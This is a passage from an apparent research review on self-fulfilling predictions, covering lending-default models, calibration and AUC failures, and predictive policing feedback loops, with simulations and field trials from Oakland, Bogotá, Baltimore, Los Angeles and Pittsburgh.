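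In the earlier example, where the default rate is 0.10 + 0.2θ, replacing the stable forecast of 12.5% with a forecast of 0% raises the average loss on the current data from 0.109 to 0.125. But if the lender acts on the new forecast, interest falls and only 10% default, which reduces the loss to 0.100. That is the lowest performative risk of any forecast, even though a forecast of 0% is not calibrated. In the case where the lender's help lowers default, the optimal forecast exaggerates the risk. A forecast of 14.3% brings default down to 7.1%, compared with 8.3% at the stable point.

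Steering benefits the borrowers in these examples because their default rates are below 50%, where defaults become easier to predict as they get rarer. Above 50%, outcomes become easier to predict as defaults get more common. A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues can be read as describing two groups whose default rates would be 60% and 40% if forecasts had no effect. If each percentage point between a forecast and 50% moves the actual default rate 0.2 points in the same direction, the stable forecasts are 62.5% and 37.5%. The optimal forecasts are about 67% and 33%, and they produce actual default rates of about 63% and 37%. The most accurate model therefore overstates the difference between the groups and also widens the actual difference, for a tiny reduction in loss.

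Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models can't be far apart if sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. This is reassuring for a developer who cares about prediction error, but what the loss measures matters more to the borrower. A lender could choose a loss that reflects profit and steer towards whatever default rate earns the most.

### Accurate models that do harm

Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that stricter calibration tests can't, in general, catch self-fulfilling labels. Multicalibration requires the predicted and observed frequencies to agree within many subgroups as well as overall. Forecasters who may randomise can always find multicalibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond to them. But these forecasts can pass every multicalibration test while explaining none of the variation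 in outcomes and having at least as high a performative risk as any competing model.

The street with the all-powerful patrols illustrates this. Suppose the forecaster randomly announces 49% on half the days and 51% on the other half. Police patrol only on the 51% days, so all the burglaries happen on the 49% days. Half of all days have a burglary, which matches the average forecast. An auditor who groups all forecasts of about 50% would call them calibrated, even though burglaries happen only when the forecast is lower.

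Besides calibration, developers measure a model's accuracy by its discrimination, or how well it ranks cases, often with a statistic called the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a random patient who survived had a higher score than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, showed that the AUC can rise because a model is hurting people. In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating those patients. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,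 so the hospital has withdrawn it from the people it helped.

As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. After the change, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 30 with fast-growing tumours do. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, even though 20 more patients die within six months. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

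van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such models exist even in a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic, one treatment, and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. They then calculated what would happen under a range of plausible treatment effects, and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. No patient data went into this, so it can't show how often hospitals deploy such models. The reverse can also happen. As with the readmission forecasts that follow-up care made look wrong, effective treatment of high-risk patients can lower the AUC, and managers might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

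They also proved that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed any group's outcomes. Either the decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for people on whom the treatment had no effect. The lending example is consistent with this because neither forecast was calibrated both times. The lender's stable forecast of 12.5% was calibrated after deployment but not on the original loans, of which 10% defaulted. The original forecast of 10% was calibrated on those loans but wrong about the new ones.

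That first mismatch was the lender's best clue that the forecast was affecting default, and retraining removed it. A lender looking for self-fulfilment should therefore keep the old model and its predictions. Even with those records, a recession could produce the same mismatch. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only some caregivers get access to the model and researchers compare patient outcomes between the two groups. A lender could randomise branches in the same way, and a police department could randomise districts.

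### Performative power

How much a forecast changes its outcome depends on who makes it. A traffic app that millions of drivers follow can cause a jam with its predictions, while one motorist's guess has no effect on the roads. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this influence performative power, defined as the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by taking any one of a specified set of actions. If switching every borrower from a low interest rate to a high one would make 15 in 100 default who otherwise would have repaid, and would prevent no defaults, the lender's power over default is at least 0.15. Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much a firm can gain by steering people's behavior, so a firm with no such power can gain only by learning to predict that behavior.

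In a simple market model that the survey describes, a monopoly has the most power, but firms' power falls to zero once a second firm offers an identical service, because customers can switch. Real borrowers have fewer options than the customers in that model, particularly if every lender uses the same credit score. People whom the police have flagged can't switch to another police force. The same label could therefore have a stronger effect when a public agency acts on it than when one lender among many does, though the theory doesn't quantify the difference.

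Researchers have measured performative power in the field, though for web search rather than risk labels. Mendler-Dünner and others ran a randomised experiment with a browser extension that rearranged people's search results, and found that consistently moving the top result down could divert as much as 66% of its traffic. They then considered a hypothetical price-comparison site, assuming that 80% of its search visitors come from Google and that 70% of these visitors arrive when it ranks in the top two. Allowing for a smaller effect in second place, they calculated that Google could influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. That figure depends on the assumed shares as well as the measured effect on clicks.

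### What researchers can estimate

In their credit experiment, Perdomo and colleagues took a public dataset of borrowers and assumed that applicants would adjust some of their characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. They left each person's default outcome unchanged. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants adjusted a little and failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. This supports the convergence theorem, but it is not evidence that risk labels cause defaults, as a lender's high interest rate does in the paper's opening example, because scores could not affect who defaulted in the simulation.

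Kehrenberg and colleagues separate the two mechanisms and suggest that the effect of the interest rate may be easier to handle, since a lender could predict default for each possible rate. This requires data in which similar borrowers paid different rates. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proposed using the earlier prediction as an extra input when modelling the outcome. This may fail if the interest rate follows exactly and smoothly from the borrower's characteristics, because the data never include the same kind of borrower at two different rates. It can work if the lender randomises some predictions. It can also work if predictions fall into a few categories, because borrowers just on either side of a boundary are nearly alike, like the drivers in Hansen's study of blood-alcohol limits.

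According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, researchers have applied this approach to records from an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin. If the warnings led to effective help, a high predicted risk should have made a student less likely to drop out than a similar student with a lower prediction. Lenders and police departments could run the same test if they had stored every prediction and the action that followed.

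Estimating how applicants adjust their characteristics requires stronger assumptions. In *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2025) compare the population before and after a model is deployed to infer a cost function, which describes how hard it is for people to change. They show that a few deployments can't reveal an arbitrary cost function, so they restrict it to one mathematical family and assume that people weigh the benefit of changing against the cost. They demonstrated the method on a credit-scoring dataset. It is designed for people who respond deliberately to a model, so it doesn't apply to secret scores.

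*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an error in one round of retraining carries over into the next. In the lending example, a forecast that is 1 point too high because of an unlucky sample raises the next default rate by 0.2 points, which hardly matters. If the response were 0.9 points instead, errors would build up, and after many rounds a standard 95% confidence interval would contain the true stable forecast only about 61% of the time. The paper derives intervals that account for the inherited error and tests them on synthetic data, a partly simulated school intervention, and a system that trains on its own choices among language-model responses.

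Strong feedback also makes guarantees harder to obtain. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study sets of possible outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They measure feedback with a number L, which is zero if the model has no effect on the data. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee informative sets in every possible environment. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires 4 times as much data as no feedback, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much.

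In their lending model, receiving a loan changes the borrower's chance of default, and L is the size of that change multiplied by the greatest concentration of applicants at any score. If a loan raises the chance of default by 15 percentage points and no score interval of width 0.01 contains more than 2% of applicants, L is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. The lender then needs about twice as much data. This is a worst-case calculation, and their credit experiment is again partly simulated.

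Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, examine what happens when a model affects the people in its training sample differently from everyone else. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the wider population contradicts them. For instance, a lender's existing customers might default at the predicted rate because the lender has already raised their interest rates, while new applicants behave differently. They prove limits on the resulting error and find a trade-off between using predictions to change the world and learning from the data afterwards. They illustrate the limits with real data on people assigned to job training with the help of predictions.

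The main field evidence in this body of work comes from the search experiment, the Wisconsin records and the job-training data, none of which concerns policing, credit or fraud. Perdomo and colleagues and Mahrous and Di Pietro used real borrowers' characteristics in their credit experiments but assumed how the borrowers would respond. The example used a response of 0.2, but for an actual lender the response could be larger, close to zero or negative.

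## A simulated patrol model in Oakland that learns from what patrols find

Officers who act on a crime forecast also write many of the records used to make the next one, so a feedback loop can easily start. PredPol, one of the most widely used forecasting programs in the United States, grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, on whether crimes follow each other as aftershocks follow earthquakes. According to the technology site Motherboard, officers on patrol checked a laptop in the car for small red boxes, each marking a 500-by-500-foot area where the program rated crime most likely during their shift.

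### How PredPol scores a cell

The program divides a city into cells and estimates a daily crime rate for each one. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for cell r at time t as

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the cell's background rate. The sum covers every earlier recorded incident in that cell, and t_i is the time of incident i. Each incident immediately raises the rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Over all the following days, one incident adds a total of θ further expected incidents.

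For example, suppose a cell has a background rate of μ = 0.05 burglaries a day, or one every 20 days, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.07. A burglary raises the rate to 0.071. The increase halves in about ten days and adds up to 0.3 extra burglaries in total. The program fits μ, θ and ω to past records, and the police send officers to the cells with the highest rates.

Expecting aftershocks is reasonable, since burglars return to places they know and gang violence provokes retaliation. The company presented the absence of race from the formula as a safeguard. But the formula relies on recorded incidents, and crime records are much less complete than earthquake records. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes one explanation that the method suits earthquakes better because seismographs are everywhere, so "wherever an earthquake happens, you'll find it".

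### Oakland's drug records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve*, tried the published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because health surveys measure drug use without relying on the police. To estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid, they combined a 2011 national survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's real demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

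They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This result involved no feedback, because the patrols were hypothetical and did not change the records, so the algorithm only reproduced the pattern already in them.

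Lum and Isaac added feedback in a further simulation. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they increased the crimes observed there by 20% and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. This growing gap came entirely from detection, because drug use did not increase in the simulation. The simulation shows that the algorithm can sustain a feedback loop, but the 20% was an assumption, and no one measured how many more drug crimes Oakland's officers would have found.

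Critics objected that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors. This reasonably defends the broad contrast, but police are more likely to notice drug use on a street corner than in a living room, so some of the 200-fold gap may reflect where drug use is visible. Lum's better reply is that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey. Even if the records were initially representative, adding 20% more incidents wherever the algorithm sends patrols would make them unrepresentative.

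Oakland did not adopt PredPol. The city set aside $150,000 for the software in January 2015, but the police department withdrew the request in April, after its head of research began to fear that the program would lead to more disproportionate stops of minorities. Eticas Foundation's *Predictive Policing Oakland, California* wrongly lists the program as implemented there in 2015. Lum and Isaac's study did not involve actual PredPol predictions, as The Markup (2021) points out.

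The company also leaves drug offences and arrests out of its data. Sean Malinowski, a Los Angeles police officer who worked with the researchers, told Motherboard that it left arrests out to prevent a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Lum and Isaac therefore demonstrated the loop on a type of crime that PredPol says it doesn't forecast and that police mostly have to find for themselves.

### Balls in an urn

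Ensign and colleagues simplified the problem so that they could solve it exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers an incident there, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The share of red balls is both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues generously assume that the officer discovers incidents at the true crime rate.

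Suppose first that A and B have the same crime rate. Patrols should then be split evenly, but nothing pushes the urn towards an even split. If 60% of the balls are red, A gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new balls are red. The share of red balls drifts at random and then settles, because each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills up. Its final value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls.

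If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. If it starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the numbers of past incidents in the two Oakland areas with the most records, it would almost certainly stay close to its initial 62% red. Even if the two areas were equally dangerous, the officer could patrol them forever without learning this from the records.

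If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Say the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If both start with the same number of balls, B at first gains 11 for every 10 that A gains. B then gets slightly more patrols, which add still more balls for B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols eventually approaches 100%, although 52% would match the crime rates.

The shift toward B can be very slow. If each area starts with 100 balls, the average growth rates imply that, with one officer, it would take nearly 3 million days for B to have even twice as many balls as A. The shift is faster in a program like PredPol, which drops or discounts old records, because new records then make up more of the total.

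In their Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues allowed for this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. They used Lum and Isaac's estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day as the true rates in the top two areas. The top area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share converged to 100%. The same happened when they paired the top area with a randomly chosen one, though its share should have been 61.0%. The random area had only 7 recorded incidents to the top area's 609, although its estimated drug use was nearly two thirds as high.

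These figures come from the urn model, not from PredPol. Ensign and colleagues also ran the PredPol algorithm for a simulated year, training it each day on the previous 180 days of records. Its forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not converge on the correct shares. This is evidence that the algorithm was unreliable on such data, but not that it would have sent every officer to one area.

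### Crimes that the public reports

Residents can report a crime regardless of where officers are patrolling, so Ensign and colleagues extended the urn model to include crimes reported by residents as well as those discovered by officers. According to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, while officers on the scene report about 6%.

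Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a visiting officer discovers incidents, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. The weights w_d and w_r determine how much discovered and reported incidents count, and they add up to 1. If B has the higher discovery rate, A's long-run share of patrols is

x = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A / (w_d(d_B − d_A)))

where ν = ½ + w_r(r_A + r_B) / (2w_d(d_B − d_A)).

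If crime rates are 0.2 in A and 0.3 in B, and discovery and reporting are accurate and equally weighted, then ν is 3 and the fraction under the root is 2, so x = 3 − √7, or about 0.354. A gets about 35% of the patrols when 40% would be right. At that split, A gains 0.135 balls a day on average, 0.035 from patrols and 0.1 from residents' reports, while B gains 0.247. A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones, so the split no longer changes.

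The formula gives very different results depending on how much the discovered incidents count:

| Weight on discovered incidents | A's share of patrols, crime rates 0.2 and 0.3 | A's share of patrols, crime rates 0.10 and 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (discovered incidents only) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 35.4% | 46.4% |
| 0.06 | 39.7% | 47.5% |
| 0 (reported incidents only) | 40.0% | 47.6% |

As Ensign and colleagues stress, public reports can weaken the feedback but can't entirely remove it, though little remains in these examples. If victims report most of the recorded cases of a crime, patrols should barely distort the forecast through this loop. Drug possession has no victim to call the police, so it belongs nearer the top of the table.

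### Discarding some of what patrols find

To remove the feedback, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding each discovered incident with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. Suppose police patrol area A on 90% of days and area B on 10%, and have a 10% chance of finding an incident on each day of patrol in either area. Over 1,000 days, they would find about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of those from A and 10% of those from B leaves about 9 from each. Survey statisticians make a similar adjustment when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be selected. All reported incidents stay in the data because they don't depend on where officers patrol.

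With this correction, the urn converged on the right shares in the Oakland simulation, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them. The method only filters the incoming data, so a police department could use it without access to the program's code. The department would have to record who discovered each incident, though.

The filter corrects for how often officers visit each area, but not for what they do there. If they search everyone they meet in A and only drive through B, they will find more incidents per visit in A even if both areas have the same crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might not work when discovered and reported incidents no longer match actual crime.

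### Harcourt's ratchet

The law professor Bernard Harcourt had earlier made a similar argument about people instead of places. In *Against Prediction* (2007), he criticised the use of statistical forecasts to decide whom to police and punish. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains Harcourt's model in a review of the book, *Harcourt contra divinationem*. The model has a majority and a minority that police can tell apart by some visible trait, and the minority is more likely to offend. Harcourt called the result of profiling on that trait a "ratchet effect". Diggit Magazine quotes a definition of the effect as a growing mismatch between the people who offend and the people who have been arrested, convicted or otherwise drawn into the justice system.

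Suppose a town has 20,000 minority residents, of whom 6% offend each year, and 80,000 majority residents, of whom 4% do. The minority then accounts for 27% of offenders every year. Police can check 10,000 people a year, and in the first year they divide the checks equally between the groups. They catch 300 minority offenders and 200 majority offenders, so the minority makes up 60% of those caught. If police then divide each year's checks in the ratio of the previous year's catches, the minority's share of those caught rises to 69% in the second year and 77% in the third.

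An extra ball in the urn only affects where the officer goes next, but an extra catch also gives someone a record. The Texas and Massachusetts studies suggest that a first record can reduce people's employment and lead to more crime. A detection effect in the statistics can therefore lead to an outcome effect, a change in people's employment and later offending.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Relying on public reports prevents most of the urn's distortion only if people report crime at the same rate everywhere. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined what happens when reporting rates differ. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, covering the first half of 2014. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of residents who had been victims of crime ranged from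 5% to 18%, and the share of those victims who had told the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crime with an aftershock model similar to PredPol's, matched it to each district's victimisation rate, and then randomly deleted crimes to represent those that go unreported. They trained a forecasting model on what remained. For each day, they compared the 50 one-kilometre cells where the model forecast the most crime to the true hot spots, the 50 cells with the most expected crime. The simulation included no patrols, so it had no feedback loop.

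Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city and the lowest reporting rate. On average, the model gave it only 20.4% as many hot spots as it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126.1% of the correct number. The least dangerous cell the model selected in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe had, on average, 2.7 times as much true crime as the least dangerous cell it selected in Kennedy. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crime in each cell, produced similar errors.

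Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in many districts close to the right level, but did not always place them in the right cells. The adjustment multiplies every cell in a district by the same number, although by chance a larger share of crimes goes unreported in some cells than in others. A more precise correction would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a more modest check, which compares an area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime records. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much crime went unreported.

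The neighbourhoods this problem will affect are hard to predict. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which people reported 44% of assaults where both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. A forecast based on public reports could therefore send too many patrols to a Black neighbourhood in one city and too few to one in another city.

### Hot spots from random crime

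Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, started with unbiased data, scattering crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells so that no cell was really more dangerous than another. Every crime had a baseline chance of about 30% of being recorded, and this chance rose with the forecast for its cell, to represent extra police. Even so, by day 10 the cells had visibly separated into a heavily recorded group and the rest. A cell that happened to have a few more crimes than usual got a higher forecast, which brought more police and therefore more recorded crimes. When police presence added little to the baseline, the groups did not separate.

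Chapman and colleagues concluded that the choice of model alone can create a biased loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, object that one of Chapman's own tests is evidence against this. When police presence added no records, PredPol correctly treated the random crime as background and predicted no hot spots. That test changed the data but not the model, so it can't show that the model caused the loop.

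The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the loop needs both records that depend on patrols and a model that uses those records to send more patrols to the same places. Changing either could stop the loop.

Chapman and colleagues also tried to simulate Kent, a county in south-east England, with more realistic data, but there were too few crimes per cell for the model to work properly, and they called the results inconclusive. The data also came from Hackney, a London borough that they mistakenly describe as an urban part of Kent.

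### Ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore

Police sent officers to crime hot spots long before PredPol, so the software's feedback loop matters less if the older method has one too. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of Baltimore. They represented ordinary hot-spot policing with a density map, which places a smooth bump at the location of each past crime and adds the bumps together. One version of the map used the past month's records, and another used a longer history that covered a year when the simulation began.

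Semsar and colleagues took real crime records from Oakland, treated them as a complete record of crime, and simulated 300 days from January 2019. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers had a 75% chance between them. The detected crimes were added to the next day's data. They ran the simulation under eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without public reports of 40% of crimes, and with all types of crime or only aggravated assault.

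PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in five settings when measured by share of police, and in six once crime was taken into account. But patrols under PredPol became more unevenly distributed between neighbourhoods in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with the one-month map and in three with the longer history. An analyst who maps last month's recorded crimes can therefore start a loop without sophisticated software, and using a longer history seems to slow it down.

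PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data on aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used data on all crimes. With the all-crimes data, the areas it most often over-policed included the mostly white neighbourhoods of Mount Vernon and Canton. Lum and Isaac's finding about race therefore reflects Oakland's drug records and can't be assumed to hold for other cities or crimes.

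Real crime patterns changed during the 300 days, so feedback may not explain all of the drift in the Baltimore results. Semsar and colleagues also assumed the same reporting rate for every neighbourhood, which excludes the problem found in Bogotá.

### If patrols change crime

In all of these simulations, the amount of crime stays the same however many officers patrol, which Semsar and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. Police departments use forecasts because they expect patrols to deter crime, and field trials have had mixed results.

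When the urn learns only from discovered incidents and the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B should eventually get every patrol. That changes if patrols reduce crime. Suppose they reduce an area's crime in proportion to its share of patrols, by 20% if it gets them all. With nearly all patrols in B, crime there falls to about 8.8%, while in A it stays at about 10%. A visit to A is then more likely to find an incident than a visit to B, so A's share of the balls grows until A gets 29% of the patrols and both areas have a crime rate of about 9.4%.

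In this example, deterrence prevents the runaway loop if full patrols cut crime by more than about 9%. If the rates were 20% and 30%, patrols would have to cut crime by more than a third. The simulations are therefore most likely to exaggerate the loop where areas have similar rates and patrols work well.

Deterrence is also a problem for the filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed as a correction. The filter recovers the crime rate under the current patrols, not the rate without them, so an area where patrols deter crime well would look safe and lose some officers.

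Patrols might instead increase crime. If arrests for trivial offences in B led to more offending, B's true crime rate would rise along with its patrols. This would speed up the feedback loop and make the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

Harcourt also argued that profiling can raise total crime if the profiled group responds less to policing than other people do. For example, if police in a town moved checks from the majority to the minority, this might deter 50 minority offences but lead to 80 more majority offences. Police would catch more offenders per check, but the town would have 30 more crimes.

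*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) describes a simulation for Bolivia in which patrols reduce crime at hot spots but push some of it elsewhere, and people report more crime when they trust the authorities. Because the simulation counts actual and reported crime separately, a reform that builds trust can raise reported crime without any increase in actual crime. The responses to patrols are built into the model, so it can't test whether they occur in reality.

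How much more crime targeted patrols find is also uncertain. Lum and Isaac assumed 20% more, but in a Pittsburgh trial described by Akpinar and colleagues, 20,000 hot-spot patrols led to only 4 arrests. Officers can record an incident without arresting anyone, but so few arrests would create little feedback in a model that learns from arrest data.

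## What happened when patrols followed the forecasts in Los Angeles and elsewhere

From November 2011 to January 2013, the Los Angeles police tried out the algorithm behind PredPol in the Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions. Each day the software marked 20 boxes on a map of the division, and a police analyst marked 20 on another. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know which it was. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and officers could patrol the boxes whenever they had spare time.

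According to the summary of the trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), an average amount of patrol time in the boxes reduced crime by an estimated 7.4% with the software's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The trial randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers have more time for the boxes on quiet days, so crime could be lower on heavily patrolled days even if the patrols deterred nobody.

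Two of the three authors had a commercial interest in the software. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, recounts that Brantingham and Mohler turned their research into the company PredPol in January 2012, while the trial was under way. (William Isaac is himself a co-author of the critical Oakland study.)

### Arrests inside the boxes

Brantingham and colleagues used the trial's records to check whether the software changed how many people the police arrested, and whom. In this table, the software figures for North Hollywood are scaled up because that division had 70 software days and 82 analyst days.

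| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst / software | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in boxes, analyst / software | Arrests in whole division, analyst / software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 | 1,016 / 1,092 |
| North Hollywood | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 | 1,614 / 1,531 |
| Southwest | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 | 2,840 / 2,702 |

Police made nearly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on software days as on analyst days, 326 compared with 169. But the software had picked places with more crime, and its boxes contained 3,672 recorded crimes, compared with 1,699 in the analysts' boxes. Arrests per recorded crime therefore did not rise significantly in any division, and they fell significantly in Foothill.

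This comparison is some evidence against a large detection effect. Most reported burglaries and thefts don't lead to an arrest, but an officer who comes across an offence can often arrest someone on the spot. If the software's boxes had no more underlying crime than the analysts' boxes, and officers had made the 157 extra arrests for offences they found themselves, there would have been about 18 arrests per 100 recorded crimes, rather than the actual figure of about 9. Officers may still have recorded more minor offences without arresting anyone, since the crime count covered every type of offence.

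Across whole divisions, arrests hardly changed. The boxes accounted for only 3% of them on analyst days and 6% on software days.

The ethnic shares of arrests also did not change significantly in the boxes or in the divisions. In the boxes, the Black share rose from 2 of 33 arrests to 9 of 61 in Foothill and from 70% to 76% in Southwest, and stayed at 26% in North Hollywood. Differences this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests the test could easily have missed a moderate shift. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged share doesn't show that the arrests were fair to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

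Isaac reanalysed the same box arrests as rates per head of population and concluded the opposite, that the software had significantly increased arrests of Black people. His adjustment is doubtful because the same people live in a division on software days and analyst days, so dividing by population can't alter the proportional change between the two. He also seems to have run the statistical test on arrests per 100,000 residents as though these rates were counts of arrests. In Foothill, where only 3.4% of residents are Black, that would make 2 and 9 arrests look like a much larger sample.

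Neither analysis tests the runaway loop from the Oakland simulations. The forecasts used reported crimes, so arrests in the boxes did not feed into later maps. Randomly alternating the days would have hidden a slow loop anyway, because crimes from software days and analyst days went into the same records, and both kinds of map could draw on them. Officers patrolled on both kinds of day, so the trial compared two ways of choosing boxes and couldn't show what would have happened in the same boxes without patrols.

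### Predicted hot spots with and without patrols

In a Pittsburgh trial reported in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill divided each of the city's six police zones into halves with similar amounts of past violence. Each week for a year from November 2017, the researchers forecast hot spots in both halves but gave the police the list for only one. The halves took turns having their list shared, and hot spots in the other half got policing as usual.

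Each list had six hot spots per zone, each the size of a PredPol box. Three were chronic, chosen by their average number of serious violent crimes over the past 12 months. The other three were temporary, places where a neural network predicted a rise above the usual level. Hot spots on the list got about 13 extra patrols a week, and those not on it got about 2.

The patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults over the year, a reduction of 25.3%, which implies about 71 crimes instead of 95. If crimes happened independently of each other, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly 6% of the time, so the raw comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Fitzpatrick and colleagues got a clearer result from a regression, in which each additional patrol was associated with less crime. Officers decided how often to patrol each hot spot, which could have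 biased the regression, but the researchers found no sign that officers had favoured either the safer or the more violent ones.

In the Pittsburgh trial, only foot patrols had a measurable effect on crime. Crime did not move to neighbouring areas, and it may have fallen slightly there too. The patrols in the trial led to only four arrests, two for minor drug offences and two after emergency calls about domestic disturbances. City policy was for officers to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, so a department with more aggressive tactics could have very different arrest numbers.

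If the effect is real, these forecasts were partly self-defeating, which affects later forecasts when a department retrains the software on the results. Suppose place A would have 10 violent crimes a year without extra patrols and place B would have 8. Patrols cut A's total by a quarter, to 7.5. Software that ranks places by last year's crimes now puts B first, the patrols move there, and violence in A returns to 10. A then ranks first again, and the patrols return. Patrols therefore alternate between the two places, whereas feedback in the Oakland simulations concentrated them in one.

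Forecast-led patrols have not reduced crime everywhere. Isaac cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which districts that used predictive models had no significant change in property crime compared with the other districts.

### PredPol boxes that police never received

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found a natural comparison in an American jurisdiction that she agreed not to name, which has more than a million residents. PredPol gave officers there 24 boxes per district for each day shift. Until 20 November 2019, the software based these boxes on aggravated assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, burglaries from cars and emergency calls about shots fired. The department then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old set in the background, but officers no longer saw it.

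These unseen boxes became the control group. Jabri compared old-style boxes from months when officers received them with old-style boxes from months when they did not. She adjusted for boxes that also appeared on the new list, each box's recent crimes, and changes over time within each district. The official in charge told her that the timing of the change was essentially random, and officers had little reason to notice it.

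Sending a box to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes, counting each box once per day shift. That is nearly a third of the average of 9.3. For a district with 24 boxes, it means about one crime prevented every two weeks. The estimate is imprecise. In the fullest specification, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost 6 crimes prevented per 1,000 boxes to practically none. Including the eight surrounding boxes made the total reduction larger, which suggests that the crime did not simply move nearby.

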